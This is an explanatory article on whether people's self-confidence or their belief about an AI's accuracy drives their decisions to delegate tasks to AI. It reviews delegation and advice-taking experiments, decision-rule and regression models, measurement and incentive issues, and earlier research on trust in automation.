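# Self-confidence and belief about AI accuracy as drivers of delegation to AI

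## What would it mean for confidence or belief to drive delegation?

Delegation to artificial intelligence (AI) means using an AI system's answer in place of one's own. For example, a programmer delegates by accepting a suggested line of code unchanged, and a traveller by booking an itinerary that a chatbot drew up. Psychologists, economists and researchers in human–computer interaction often explain people's decisions to delegate by how likely they think they are to get the task right themselves and how likely they think the AI is to get it right.

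Researchers disagree about whether self-confidence or belief about the AI matters more. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, concluded from a preregistered experiment that people delegate mainly based on their beliefs about the AI. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, cite a 2022 study by Chong and colleagues that points to self-confidence instead. Both conclusions could be true, because "driving" a decision can mean several things.

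### One trial of a delegation study

Biswas and colleagues gave 240 people three kinds of task: spotting grammatical errors, planning a one-day trip and answering questions about pictures. A simulated AI assistant was available for each. The researchers had scripted its answers, so they controlled how often it was right.

Imagine a participant about to start on the grammar sentences. She answers the question "How confident are you in your ability to complete this task correctly?" by setting a slider from 0 to 100 at 60. On another slider, she rates the AI's likelihood of being right in the next trial at 70. She also rates, from 1 to 5, how far she agrees that she trusts the system and can rely on it. She is then asked, "Do you want to answer this yourself, or let the AI answer for you?" After she chooses and submits, she sees the AI's answer, the correct answer, and her own if she gave one.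 She rates everything again and goes on to the next sentence.

Her 60 is her self-confidence, which is a person's stated certainty that their own answer or performance on a task will be correct. Her 70 is her belief about AI accuracy, or belief for short, which is a person's stated probability that the AI will answer correctly. Neither number has to be accurate. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match actual rates of being correct. The assistant in the grammar task was right only 30 per cent of the time, so someone who kept rating it at 70 would be badly calibrated.

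Trust, by contrast, is a willingness to depend on a system. Someone may give a chatbot 90 out of 100 for accuracy on a tax question and still not want to rely on it for a tax return. Spitzer and Holstein (2026) add in *Believing vs. Achieving* that trust concerns a system as a whole, while a judgement of correctness concerns one particular decision. They distinguish both from "efficacy", a judgement of how well suited the person or the AI is to the task. Terms vary considerably between papers, and many call belief "confidence in the AI".

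Reliance is the behaviour of using an AI's output, whatever one feels about it. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) insist on separating reliance from attitudes such as trust because the two do not always match. People sometimes have to rely on a system they do not much trust. They can also use a system's output simply because it agrees with what they already thought, so agreement with an AI is a poor measure of reliance on it.

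Reliance covers both delegation and advice-taking. In advice-taking, the person sees the AI's answer and decides how far to adopt it. Researchers often study this with a set-up called the judge-advisor system, in which the human is the judge and the AI is the advisor. Colombatto and colleagues, for example, asked people to write plans for events such as a camping trip or a dinner party, let them call up an AI-written plan, and measured reliance by how closely the two texts resembled each other. In the grammar trial, by contrast, delegation is all or nothing.

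A person who delegates usually chooses without seeing the AI's answer, so she has to base her belief about its accuracy on how the task looks and on past experience. A person taking advice can inspect the answer, and if it looks absurd, she immediately lowers her estimate that it is right and no longer acts on the belief she stated beforehand. Delegation studies are therefore better suited to measuring how much a stated belief affects the choice.

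### A rule for someone who only wants the right answer

Suppose the participant cares only about getting a correct answer. Let $b$ be her belief about the AI's accuracy and $c$ her confidence in her own, both in points out of 100. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) formalizes the problem by giving a correct final answer a value of 1 and a wrong one 0, whoever produced it. The expected value of delegating is then the chance that the AI is right, and the expected value of keeping the task is the chance that she is, so she should delegate whenever $b > c$. If $b = 70$ and $c = 60$, she delegates and expects ten more correct answers per hundred than she would get alone.

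A person deciding whether to delegate needs to compare her chance of being right on the specific question with the AI's. In Li and Steyvers's framework, the AI attaches a confidence score to each answer. They derive a switch-point, the score at which the AI's chance of being right equals the person's own. She should use her own answer when the score is below the switch-point and the AI's when it is above. For example, an assistant that is right 70 per cent of the time overall might be right 95 per cent of the time on short sentences and 45 per cent on long ones. Someone with a 60 per cent chance of being right on both kinds should delegate only the short ones.

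People want other things besides accuracy. Some like to keep a decision in their own hands, and some are glad to be spared the work. Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2017), in *The intrinsic value of choice*, list both among the things a sensible person might weigh before delegating, next to the expected payoff. A single number can carry them. Let a correct answer pay an amount $R$, and let $V$ be what it is worth to her, in the same currency, to do the task herself, after subtracting the effort it costs. Keeping the task is then worth $Rc/100 + V$, and delegating is worth $Rb/100$. She delegates when

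$$b - c > k, \qquad \text{where } k = \frac{100\,V}{R}.$$

The threshold $k$ is measured in rating points. If it is positive, it is the participant's control premium, the expected success she is willing to give up to keep the decision herself. If it is negative, saving effort matters more to her than control, and she will delegate even to an AI she thinks is slightly worse than she is. For the same participant, with $b = 70$ and $c = 60$, a threshold of $k = 15$ is larger than the gap of 10, so she keeps the task even though she expects the AI to do better. With a £10 prize, that threshold makes doing the task herself worth £1.50 to her.

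The closest test of the rule, and of how large $k$ is in practice, involves no AI. In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2012) showed students quiz questions, some that they would later answer themselves and some that an anonymous partner would. The students estimated the chance of a correct answer to each. Later they made a series of choices about whether a $20 payment should depend on one of their own questions or one of their partner's. Of the 84 students whose choices the economists analysed individually, 45 never went against their own estimates. Another 24 behaved as though they had a fixed threshold other than zero, usually in favour of themselves. The remaining 15 fitted no threshold. The average threshold was between 3 and 6 points, depending on the value assigned to students whose choices only narrowed it to a range.

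That figure is probably somewhat low. The choice screen showed students the two probabilities they had stated earlier, which made it awkward to choose against them. In another condition without stated probabilities, students bet on themselves more often, and Owens and colleagues estimated the corresponding threshold at about 7 points.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues found a far larger premium when the delegate was an algorithm. Participants tried to pick the winning shape from a pair, or could pay an "artificial advisor" with a known success rate to pick for them. The winner was random. With £10 at stake, the average participant was indifferent between choosing and delegating only when the advisor's expected payoff was £2.50 more than they thought they could earn alone, which is a $k$ of 25 points. But participants varied widely, and the researchers asked them to estimate their own accuracy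 only once, at the end. If some felt more confident about particular pairs than their overall estimate suggests, part of the 25 points reflects self-confidence.

A preference for control and high self-confidence can lead to the same choices. A person with $b = 70$, $c = 60$ and $k = 15$ falls 5 points short of delegating, and so does a person with $b = 70$, $c = 75$ and $k = 0$. Anyone who sees only their choices cannot tell which explanation applies. This is why Owens and colleagues warn against inferring beliefs from choices, and why delegation studies collect ratings.

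### From the rule to a regression

Nobody applies a threshold with perfect consistency. To allow for that, suppose that on each trial a random disturbance shifts the gap up or down before she compares it with $k$. If the disturbance follows a logistic distribution (a bell-shaped curve much like the normal) with spread $s$, the probability that she delegates is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b - c - k)/s}}.$$

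The odds of delegating are this probability divided by the probability of not delegating. Taking the logarithm gives something simpler:

$$\text{log odds} = -\frac{k}{s} + \frac{1}{s}\,b - \frac{1}{s}\,c.$$

This is a logistic regression with two predictors. Researchers who have both ratings can fit a joint model, meaning a regression that predicts delegation from self-confidence and belief together:

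$$\text{log odds} = \beta_0 + \beta_b\,b + \beta_c\,c.$$

Each $\beta$ on a rating is a log-odds coefficient, which is the change in the logarithm of the odds of delegating when that rating rises by one unit. If people follow the comparison rule, $\beta_b$ should be $1/s$ and $\beta_c$ should be $-1/s$, equal in size and opposite in sign.

With $s = 10$, the two coefficients are 0.1 and −0.1. Papers that rescale the ratings to run from 0 to 1 would report 10 and −10 for the same behaviour. If $k = 0$, the participant with $b = 70$ and $c = 60$ has log odds of 1, or a 73 per cent chance of delegating. If $k = 15$, her log odds are −0.5 and the chance is 38 per cent. The control premium lowers the intercept $\beta_0$ but leaves both coefficients unchanged, so it does not change the prediction about them if it is the same for everybody.

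The absolute size of the coefficients mostly reflects how consistently a person follows the rule. Someone with $s = 2$, who hardly ever departs from it, has coefficients of 0.5 and −0.5, which are five times as large, but weighs the two judgements in the same proportion. Only the ratio between $\beta_b$ and $\beta_c$ measures the judgements' relative weight, so a larger coefficient on belief in one study than in another need not mean that belief counts for more there.

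Replacing the joint model with a single predictor, the gap $b - c$, assumes how the two beliefs are weighted instead of testing it. *Polynomial regression and response surface methodology* (2024) explains that using a difference score is equivalent to entering both components and forcing their coefficients to be equal in magnitude and opposite in sign. Entering the components separately, without that constraint, lets a researcher test the assumption. Spitzer and Holstein also estimate the two weights separately in their delegation model, although their predictors are slightly different. They use how far a person's ratings of herself and of the AI on a given case depart from the general ratings she gave before starting.

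Under the comparison rule, the choice depends on both judgements. A belief of 70 about the AI's accuracy favours delegation if self-confidence is 60 and counts against it if self-confidence is 80, so the choice can't be attributed to either judgement alone.

### Weight, share and effect

So a claim that belief "drives" delegation more than self-confidence does must mean one of three narrower things, and papers switch between these meanings.

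One is weight per point, meaning whether a one-point rise in belief raises the log odds of delegating more than a one-point fall in self-confidence does. This compares $\beta_b$ with $-\beta_c$, which are equal under the comparison rule. The comparison only makes sense if a point means the same thing on both scales. Two sliders running from 0 to 100 at least look comparable. Colombatto and colleagues had people rate their confidence in themselves and in the AI from 1 ("Not confident at all") to 7 ("Very confident"). Those ratings can show whether either kind of confidence is associated with asking for advice. But a 5 for oneself and a 5 for the AI need not stand for equal chances of being right, so the comparison rule can't be translated exactly into such ratings.

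Another is the share of variation explained: of all the differences in how inclined people are to delegate, how much comes from differences in belief and how much from differences in self-confidence? This depends on the weights and also on how widely each rating is spread. Suppose that the weights are equal and that the two ratings are uncorrelated. Let belief have a standard deviation of 25 points (the standard deviation is the typical distance from the average) and self-confidence one of 15. The variance of the gap is then the sum of the two squared:

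$$25^2 + 15^2 = 625 + 225 = 850.$$

Belief contributes 625 units and self-confidence 225, or 74 per cent against 26, even though every person in this example gives a point of belief the same weight as a point of self-confidence. If people instead gave each point of self-confidence two-thirds more weight than a point of belief, self-confidence would also contribute $(\tfrac{5}{3} \times 15)^2 = 625$ units. The shares would then be equal despite the heavier weight on self-confidence.

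How much each rating varies depends heavily on the experiment's design. Biswas and colleagues set their assistant to be right 30, 60 or 90 per cent of the time depending on the task, and showed people the outcome of every trial, which gave them good reason to hold widely different beliefs about its accuracy. Spitzer and Holstein used one AI for one kind of task, guessing whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and gave no feedback along the way. Participants' self-ratings varied more from case to case than their ratings of the AI, with average within-person standard deviations of about 11.6 and 8.4 points respectively. In the same calculation as before, again with equal weights and no correlation, self-ratings account for roughly two-thirds of the variation. The same decision rule would therefore make belief the "main driver" in the first experiment and self-confidence in the second.

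Even this arithmetic works only if the ratings are uncorrelated. Grömping, a statistician, points out that the question of relative importance has a simple and unique answer only in that case. When two predictors are correlated, they share part of the variation they explain, and any way of dividing that part between them is a convention.

The remaining candidate is a causal effect, meaning the change in a person's choice when one judgement is changed and the other stays fixed. If the participant with $k = 0$ and $s = 10$ keeps her self-confidence at 60 while her belief rises from 70 to 80, her chance of delegating rises from 73 to 88 per cent. Lowering her self-confidence to 50 with belief still at 70 would have the same effect. If her belief had started at 90, ten more points would have raised her chance only from 95 to 98 per cent, because she was already very likely to delegate. So the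 effect depends on where a person starts, even when the weight is constant.

A regression coefficient equals the effect of changing confidence or belief only under certain conditions. Suppose some people enjoy new technology, so they rate the AI highly and also let it answer because they like watching it work. Their enthusiasm will inflate the coefficient on belief, and a message that raised someone else's belief by ten points would change that person's choices less than the coefficient suggests. A factor can also have a large effect even if it explains little of the variation in delegation. If everyone in a sample has nearly the same self-confidence, it explains almost none of the differences in their choices, but a training course that raised it by 30 points could still change those choices.

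### What to tell people

The choice between these meanings matters in practice because it affects whether to inform people about the AI or about themselves. Biswas and colleagues suggest indicators of how reliable an AI system is in each domain. Spitzer and Holstein describe work by Ma and colleagues, who showed people how their past confidence compared with their actual accuracy. Someone choosing between such measures needs to know how changing each judgement would affect delegation. Regression weights are a guide to that effect if the regression is sound, but shares of variation are of little use for estimating it.

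They also need to know which judgement is wrong. The participant who gives the grammar assistant a 70 when it is right 30 per cent of the time has a gap of +10 that should be −30, and seeing the AI's track record would correct it. Suppose instead that the AI is right 70 per cent of the time, and that she would get 80 per cent of the sentences right but thinks she would get 60. More information about the AI would only confirm what she already believes. She needs to learn how accurate she is, but this will help only if she delegates based partly on self-confidence and not on her belief about the AI alone.

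For some people, neither kind of information would do much. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues asked participants how well they had delegated, and on average the answers were close to the truth. The researchers took this as a sign that people knew they were losing money by keeping control and kept it anyway. For such a person, $k$ is the obstacle to delegating, and a more accurate $b$ or $c$ changes the choice only if it moves the gap past that threshold.

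## Do the questions participants answer measure two different judgements?

The comparison rule sets a participant's chance of being right on an item against the AI's chance on the same item. Researchers cannot see either estimate directly, so they ask for it, and their two questions often differ in more than whom they are about. These are the wordings from two experiments, each with 240 participants:

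| Study and moment | About oneself | About the AI | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biswas and colleagues, after every trial | "How confident are you in your ability to complete this task correctly?" | "How likely do you think AI is to answer correctly on the next trial?" | 0 to 100 |
| Spitzer and Holstein, once before the cases | "I am confident about my ability to do the task", and two similar statements | "I am confident in the AI's ability to do the task", and two similar statements | Seven steps from disagreement to agreement |
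| Spitzer and Holstein, on every case | "How well are you suited to solve this task?" | "How well is the AI suited to solve this task?" | 0% ("not at all") to 100% ("well suited") |

Spitzer and Holstein's two pairs of questions both match, because they asked the same questions about the participant and the AI. Biswas and colleagues' pair doesn't match, because they asked participants for the AI's chance of success on the next trial, but for confidence in their own ability at "this task", which could mean the next sentence or all ten.

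### What a mismatch does

Someone who regards the sentences as interchangeable would give the same rating for one sentence as for ten, because her chance of getting the next one right equals the share she expects to get right overall. But completing a ten-sentence task correctly strictly means getting every sentence right. A person with an 80 per cent chance on each has only an 11 per cent chance of that ($0.8^{10} \approx 0.11$, if her errors are independent). Probably few people read the question so literally. Still, if some participants rate the sentence and others the block, their ratings differ for reasons unrelated to how they expect to do on the next sentence.

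Whether a question covers the whole task or a single item matters more when some items are harder than others. Suppose a participant expects to get 40 per cent of long sentences right and 80 per cent of short ones, and thinks the AI gets 60 per cent of either kind. She delegates the long ones and keeps the short ones. Her self-confidence decides every choice, but if a researcher asks only about the task in general, she answers 60 per cent. That rating is the same for every sentence, so a regression on her choices cannot show that self-confidence drove them. A study that asked about the AI in general and about the person item by item would favour self-confidence, because only that rating could vary with the choices.

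Ability and probability are also different quantities. In the grammar task participants judged whether a sentence was correct, so a pure guesser would be right half the time. Someone who feels she has no ability at all might set the ability slider to 0, although her chance of being right is 50 per cent. Suppose everyone uses the slider in this way, so that an ability rating $a$ corresponds to a chance of $c = 50 + a/2$. Putting this into the comparison rule gives

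$$\text{log odds} = \frac{b - c - k}{s} = -\frac{k + 50}{s} + \frac{1}{s}\,b - \frac{1}{2s}\,a.$$

The coefficient on belief is now twice the size of the coefficient on self-confidence, even though the person weighs the two chances equally. Participants may not have used the slider this way, but the wording allows it. The distortion should be smaller for tasks where guessing rarely succeeds, such as planning a trip.

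Feedback can separate the two ratings further. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, participants learned after every trial whether the AI's answer was correct, but learned whether their own was correct only if they had given one. Someone who delegated eight sentences out of ten got feedback on the AI's answers ten times and on her own only twice, unless she had privately worked out answers to the other eight. Her belief about the AI's accuracy would reflect its track record, while her self-confidence would still rest largely on what she thought at the start.

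Spitzer and Holstein use "efficacy" for a judgement of capability, which can be a fairly stable general belief or concern a single instance. They use "confidence" only for the probability that a particular decision is correct. By these definitions, the grammar trial's question about the AI measures confidence, while its question about the participant's ability measures efficacy. The ability question closely resembles the first statement on Spitzer and Holstein's scale of general self-efficacy, so the two papers give different names to nearly the same wording.

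The distinction matters in practice when a task is hard for everyone. A meteorologist is better suited than most people to predict whether it will rain on a given day next month, but she would not rate her chance of being right very high.

### General beliefs and particular cases

Spitzer and Holstein's experiment compared what people say about a task in general with what they say when they see a specific case. Participants used a US resident's age, education, occupation and weekly working hours to decide whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. The AI was a decision tree, a simple model that sorts cases through a series of tests, and it had classified 77 per cent of a validation set correctly. The researchers drew 60 cases from that set and gave each participant 12.

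They assigned 60 people to each of four conditions. One group saw charts of how income varies with the four facts, another saw charts of how the AI's accuracy varies with them, a third saw both, and a control group saw neither. Participants then gave their general ratings. For each case, they rated themselves and the AI and chose whether to delegate, without seeing the AI's answer or learning who had been right. Afterwards, they classified all 12 cases themselves.

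The table gives average ratings as percentages. The last two columns give log-odds coefficients for delegation, calculated by adding the paper's interaction terms to its estimates for the control group.

| Information shown | Self, general | AI, general | AI, on cases | Rise in AI rating | Weight of self-rating | Weight of AI rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9 | 64.9 | 74.7 | 9.8 | −3.1 | 1.1 |
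| Income data | 79.8 | 71.4 | 77.9 | 6.5 | −4.6 | 2.0 |
| AI performance | 73.6 | 72.0 | 75.0 | 3.0 | −4.2 | 3.3 |
| Both | 74.3 | 71.5 | 79.9 | 8.5 | −3.7 | 2.3 |

People's general ratings predicted their ratings on cases. In the control group, people who rated themselves 10 points higher in general rated themselves about 5.5 points higher on cases, and those who rated the AI 10 points higher in general rated it 4.7 points higher on cases. None of the information changed this relationship for self-ratings. Among people who saw both kinds of chart, a general rating of the AI 10 points higher went with case ratings only about 1 point higher.

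Spitzer and Holstein call this anchoring, meaning that the general belief shifts later judgements towards it. But a person with a steady opinion of her abilities would produce the same correlation by reporting that opinion twice. To show that the earlier rating itself affects later ones, researchers would have to shift it experimentally, or leave it out for some participants and see whether their later ratings differ.

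The paper's other main result, which it calls "AI optimism", is that participants rated the AI higher on actual cases than they had in general, by 9.8 points in the control group. The rise was statistically significant in every condition except the one with AI performance information alone. Self-ratings changed by less than 3 points in every condition, and none of these changes was significant.

"Optimism" here is relative to the same people's earlier, general ratings of the AI. Their ratings on cases averaged between 75 and 80 per cent, close to the AI's 77 per cent accuracy on the validation set, so if anything the general ratings were too low. That comparison is loose, because being well suited to a case isn't the same as having a given chance of getting it right. The answer format also changed between the two ratings, from statements of agreement to a percentage slider. That change alone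 can't easily explain the rise, since participants' ratings of themselves went through the same change and barely moved, unless people translate agreement into percentages differently when they are judging an AI.

It is also unclear whether performance information removes optimism. Compared with the control group, people who saw only the AI's performance gave it general ratings 7 points higher and almost identical ratings on cases. The gap between their general and case ratings closed because their general ratings were higher. The group that saw both sets of charts had the same performance information, but its gap was still 8.5 points.

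The general ratings are better evidence of whether people hold two separate judgements. Compared with the control group, participants who learned about the AI's performance rated the AI 7 points higher and themselves less than 2 points higher. These figures are rough, since each group had 60 people, but they suggest that participants could revise one judgement and largely leave the other alone. Participants who received information about incomes gave higher ratings to both, by 8 points for themselves and 6.5 for the AI, which suggests that learning about a task can make it look easier for anyone, including an AI.

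In the control group, the odds of delegating fell by about 26 per cent when a participant rated herself 10 points further above her general level, and rose by about 12 per cent when she rated the AI 10 points further above her general rating of it. The self-rating thus had 2.7 times the weight of the AI rating, compared with 1.3 times among people who had seen how the AI performed. Spitzer and Holstein think information makes departures from a general belief more noticeable and so easier to act on. Another possibility is that people put more weight on their ratings of the AI once they had some evidence for them. In either case, the relative weight of the two judgements depends partly on what people have been told.

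These weights apply to departures from a general rating, while the comparison rule uses the judgements themselves. Two people might both rate the AI at 75 on a case, after the first rated it 60 in general and the second rated it 75. The rule gives their ratings of the AI the same influence. In Spitzer and Holstein's model, the first person has a discrepancy of 15 points and the second has none. The model also gives each participant a separate baseline tendency to delegate, which can absorb some of that difference.

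The ratings had much less to do with success. A trial counted as a success if the participant delegated and the AI was right, or if the participant kept the case and later classified it correctly. Participants did slightly worse when they rated themselves above their own general level. At typical values, a self-rating 10 points higher went with a chance of success less than one percentage point lower. Ratings of the AI showed only a non-significant trend in the other direction. Spitzer and Holstein conclude that people keep cases they should hand over. However, the effect is small partly because of the task itself, since delegating changes the outcome only when either the participant or the AI would be right and the other wrong.

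### When the label names something else

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) measures self-confidence by the number of practice questions participants answered correctly, so the variable contains no judgement by participants about their own ability. The study surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, who had to identify an aircraft as belonging to their own military or an adversary's. They first completed five practice rounds and learned after each whether they were right. In the main task, they gave an answer, usually received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, and could then switch.

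A practice score measures performance rather than confidence. The feedback gave people a reason to base their confidence on their score, but one person with four correct answers may conclude that she has a good eye and another that she was lucky. Many of them were lucky, since scores were close to what guessing would produce. The average was 2.65 out of 5, compared with 2.5 for guessing, and the standard deviation was 1.21, compared with about 1.12. Each additional correct answer was associated with a 1.1 percentage point lower chance of switching after AI advice. That is a small association, given that scores range only from 0 to 5, and it can't show how much people's stated judgement of their own chances would have mattered.

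Horowitz and Kahn varied their description of the algorithm from round to round, saying either that it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or that it was still being tested. They called these the high- and low-confidence conditions, so their measure of confidence in the AI wasn't a rating either. Such descriptions may well change what people believe about the AI, but we can't know by how much without asking them. The experiment shows how people respond to practice results and to descriptions of an adviser, but it is weaker evidence about the relative weight of self-confidence and belief about the AI. It also concerns advice-taking rather than delegation, because people saw the advice before deciding.

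Horowitz and Kahn also built a score for "trust in AI" from statements about AI in general. Around 62 per cent of people agreed that AI is exciting, 43 per cent that it is dangerous, 36 per cent that it is sinister and 46 per cent that it is more accurate than humans. Only the last statement comes close to measuring belief about accuracy, since someone can find AI sinister and still think it is very accurate.

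This kind of mixture is common. In *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) sort existing measures using Mayer and colleagues' 1995 model of trust in organisations. The model separates perceptions of the other party's ability, integrity and benevolence from a person's general propensity to trust, from trust itself and from the behaviour that follows. Belief about AI accuracy belongs with perceived ability. Kohn and colleagues find that researchers often confuse measuring trust with measuring what comes before or after it, and that many use their own unvalidated scales.

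Biswas and colleagues avoided part of this problem by asking separately about accuracy, trust and reliance. Each additional point on a five-point scale of propensity to trust automation was still associated with an initial belief about accuracy that was roughly 8 points higher. If they had used "I can rely on the system" instead of the accuracy question, they would have come close to asking people whether they intended to delegate.

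Suppose a trust rating $t$ reflects belief minus the person's threshold for giving up control, so that $t = b - k$. Under the comparison rule, the log odds of delegating are then $(t - c)/s$, so trust gets the same coefficient that belief would have had. This holds even if people in the sample all hold the same belief about the AI and differ only in how much they like to stay in charge. A researcher who treated trust as a measure of belief would then attribute the effect of a preference for control to expected accuracy.

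### Paying for honest ratings

Participants in these experiments can usually earn a bonus for correct answers, which gives them a reason to choose well but no direct reason to answer slider questions carefully. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies in which crowd workers made decisions with AI. Bonuses were mentioned in 52 of them, most often for performance, which was usually measured by accuracy. In a typical scheme, Spitzer and Holstein paid participants 5 pence for each delegation decision that led to a correct answer and another 5 pence for each case they later classified correctly.

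One study in the review paid people with the Brier score, which rewards accurate probabilities. A simple version pays $1 - (x - p)^2$ pounds, where $p$ is the stated probability and $x$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the person really thinks the probability is $q$, her expected payment is

$$1 - q(1-q) - (p-q)^2.$$

Only the last term depends on what she states, and it costs her nothing when $p = q$. Someone who thinks the AI has a 70 per cent chance expects 79 pence if she reports 70, 78 pence if she reports 60 and 70 pence if she reports 100. So the payment discourages large exaggerations but gives little reason to avoid small errors. A cautious person might also move her answer towards 50 to make her payment more certain.

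Self-ratings need an extra safeguard because participants can influence their own results. A participant could state a 0 per cent chance of being correct, answer wrongly on purpose and collect the full pound. Paying her at least as much for a correct answer as for a perfect forecast removes this incentive. Researchers also need her own answer to every item, including those she delegates. Spitzer and Holstein collected these answers in their final round, but they did not pay participants for accurate ratings.

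Scoring would also force researchers to ask better questions, because they can check whether an answer was correct but not whether someone was 70 per cent "suited" to a case. It is unknown whether payment would change the weights that studies find. Only 12 of the 97 studies that Kaur and colleagues reviewed discussed the effects of their incentives. One reported that rewards affected overreliance, and another that the amount at stake made no difference to people's trust in a model.

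### Asking can change the choice

Someone who uses a chatbot at work may never estimate her own chance of being right, but each participant in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues had to give 138 ratings over 30 trials, 33 of them about herself and 105 about the AI or her trust in it. Before each task, she also had to imagine how she would revise her belief if the AI's next answer were right, and if it were wrong.

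Asking participants so many questions could change how they delegate. It may prompt a comparison that they would not otherwise make. If so, they would follow the comparison rule more consistently, and both coefficients would be larger than in ordinary use, but their ratio would be the same. Asking far more often about the AI could also draw attention to it and increase the weight of belief relative to self-confidence. Participants may also feel obliged to act on the two numbers once they have stated them.

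In the quiz experiment by Owens and colleagues, students bet on themselves less often when their stated probabilities were on the screen, which is some evidence for that last effect. The reverse may also happen. Spitzer and Holstein suggest that considering whether to delegate a case may itself lead people to think better of the AI.

Researchers could measure how much asking for ratings affects participants' behaviour by having a randomly chosen group make the same choices without giving any ratings. If that group delegates about as often and reacts similarly when the AI makes a mistake, asking for ratings probably has little effect.

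### A matched pair of questions

For the grammar task, a matched pair could be "What is the chance that you would judge this sentence correctly?" and "What is the chance that the AI would judge this sentence correctly?" A researcher who writes such a pair should:

- ask about the same item and the same event, a correct answer, in both questions;
- use one percentage scale for both, and tell participants how often a guess would succeed;
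- ask after the item appears but before the participant chooses or sees the AI's answer, and vary which question comes first;
- give participants comparable feedback on themselves and on the AI, or none on either;
- record trust and practice scores as separate variables;
- collect the participant's own answer to every item, so that both ratings can earn a payment for accuracy;
- let some participants choose without rating anything.

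## How well does comparing trust with self-confidence predict the use of automation?

The idea that people weigh their self-confidence against their opinion of a machine comes from research on industrial automation in the early 1990s. Automatic controllers were turning plant operators into supervisors, who chose how much of the work to leave to the machine. Researchers wanted to know what made operators switch between manual and automatic control. They asked operators how much they trusted the machine, not how likely it was to be right, and usually subtracted self-confidence from trust.

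### The pasteurisation plant

*Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) reported four experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant. Operators could run the process by hand or use three automatic controllers. As they worked, they rated their trust in the controllers and their self-confidence in manual control, and Lee tracked how they divided the work between manual and automatic control. Some runs included faults, and a fault affected trust over several trials.

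Lee and his supervisor, Moray, published an equation for this behaviour in 1994. Williams, Yuh and Jain (2023), in *A Computational Model of Coupled Human Trust and Self-confidence Dynamics*, write it out. In slightly simpler notation, it is

$$A_t = \varphi A_{t-1} + w\,(T_t - S_t) + uB + e_t.$$

Here $A_t$ is the percentage of automatic control on trial $t$, $T_t$ is trust, $S_t$ is self-confidence, $B$ is the operator's bias towards manual operation and $e_t$ is random fluctuation. The constants $w$ and $u$ are weights, and $\varphi$ is how much of the previous trial's level carries over.

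If $\varphi = 0.5$ and $w = 5$, a fault that lowers an operator's trust by two points reduces her use of automatic control by 10 percentage points on that trial. If her trust stays low, the reduction grows to 15 percentage points on the next trial and eventually approaches 20. The bias term works much like the threshold $k$ in the comparison rule, because it allows two people with the same ratings to use the controllers to different extents. In Lee's third experiment, these biases corresponded to operators' general attitudes towards automation.

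Lee's model accounted for between 60.9 and 86.5 per cent of the variation in use of the three controllers, and it also described operators' behaviour under different fault conditions. But those percentages don't measure how much trust and self-confidence contributed, because the model also included personal biases and was autoregressive, meaning it used past values to help predict the next one. If operators each picked a favourite level of automation and drifted around it, whatever they thought of the controllers, the equation could fit them well even with $w = 0$. Measuring the contribution of the ratings would require testing how much worse the model predicts without them.

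Other evidence from the plant supports comparing trust with self-confidence, rather than using trust alone, to predict when operators use automation. According to *Understanding Is Key*, a 2018 paper on a real-world automation system, operators in the simulation turned to automatic control when they could no longer manage manually, for example during faults, even though the automation was unreliable. Low trust alone would not lead operators to use the automation, but they would use it if they had even less confidence in themselves.

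Trust in these studies differs from belief about accuracy. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, places trust between beliefs about a system and reliance on it, the two things that delegation studies try to connect. Beliefs shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on the system, and the intention leads to reliance if circumstances allow. An operator who trusts a controller may still not use it because she has no time to switch it on, or because switching it on takes more effort than it saves.

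The plant also differed from a typical AI task. An operator could watch a controller at work and take over, and Lee found that operators monitored controllers more often when they didn't trust them. Someone who asks a chatbot a question usually makes one choice and gets one answer. The comparison came from these experiments, but they don't show whether it describes how people use current AI.

### An aid better or worse than its user

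Lee and Moray's 1994 paper also introduced the "confidence vs. trust hypothesis", which predicts that people rely on a system when they trust it more than they trust themselves, and otherwise do the task themselves. Wiczorek and Meyer's *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (2019) tested this with 80 students. The students looked at pictures of vertical bars and judged from the bars' length whether each picture showed an intact or a faulty product. They worked alone at first, then with an automated aid that showed a red "Sort out" cue or a green "Pass" cue under each picture.

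Half the students had an aid whose cues were right 90 per cent of the time, and the other half had one that was right 70 per cent of the time. The researchers adjusted the pictures so that students working alone would perform better than the weaker aid but worse than the stronger one. They measured performance by sensitivity, $d'$, which is zero for someone who cannot tell faulty products from intact ones and higher for someone who can tell them apart more reliably. Without help, the students averaged 1.79, equivalent to about 81 per cent correct for someone with no bias towards either answer. The stronger aid had a sensitivity of 2.6 and the weaker one 1.05.

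After working alone, students rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were in their decisions. After 80 practice trials with the aid, they rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted it. They then completed 200 trials with it, and half of each group learned after every decision whether they had been right.

Wiczorek and Meyer measured use of the aid by how far a cue moved a student's cut-off for calling a product faulty. A red cue should make her readier to reject the product, and a green cue should make her more reluctant. The averages were as follows, with larger shifts meaning that students followed the cues more:

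| Aid | Feedback | Shift after red | Shift after green | Sensitivity with aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% accurate | Yes | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| 90% accurate | No | 0.8 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| 70% accurate | Yes | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| 70% accurate | No | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.6 |

Several predictions about trust held. Students followed the better aid more. Those who trusted their aid more after practice performed better with it and were more inclined to follow its green cues ($r = 0.31$), but trust was not correlated with following red cues. Feedback increased use of the aids and improved performance for students with the better one.

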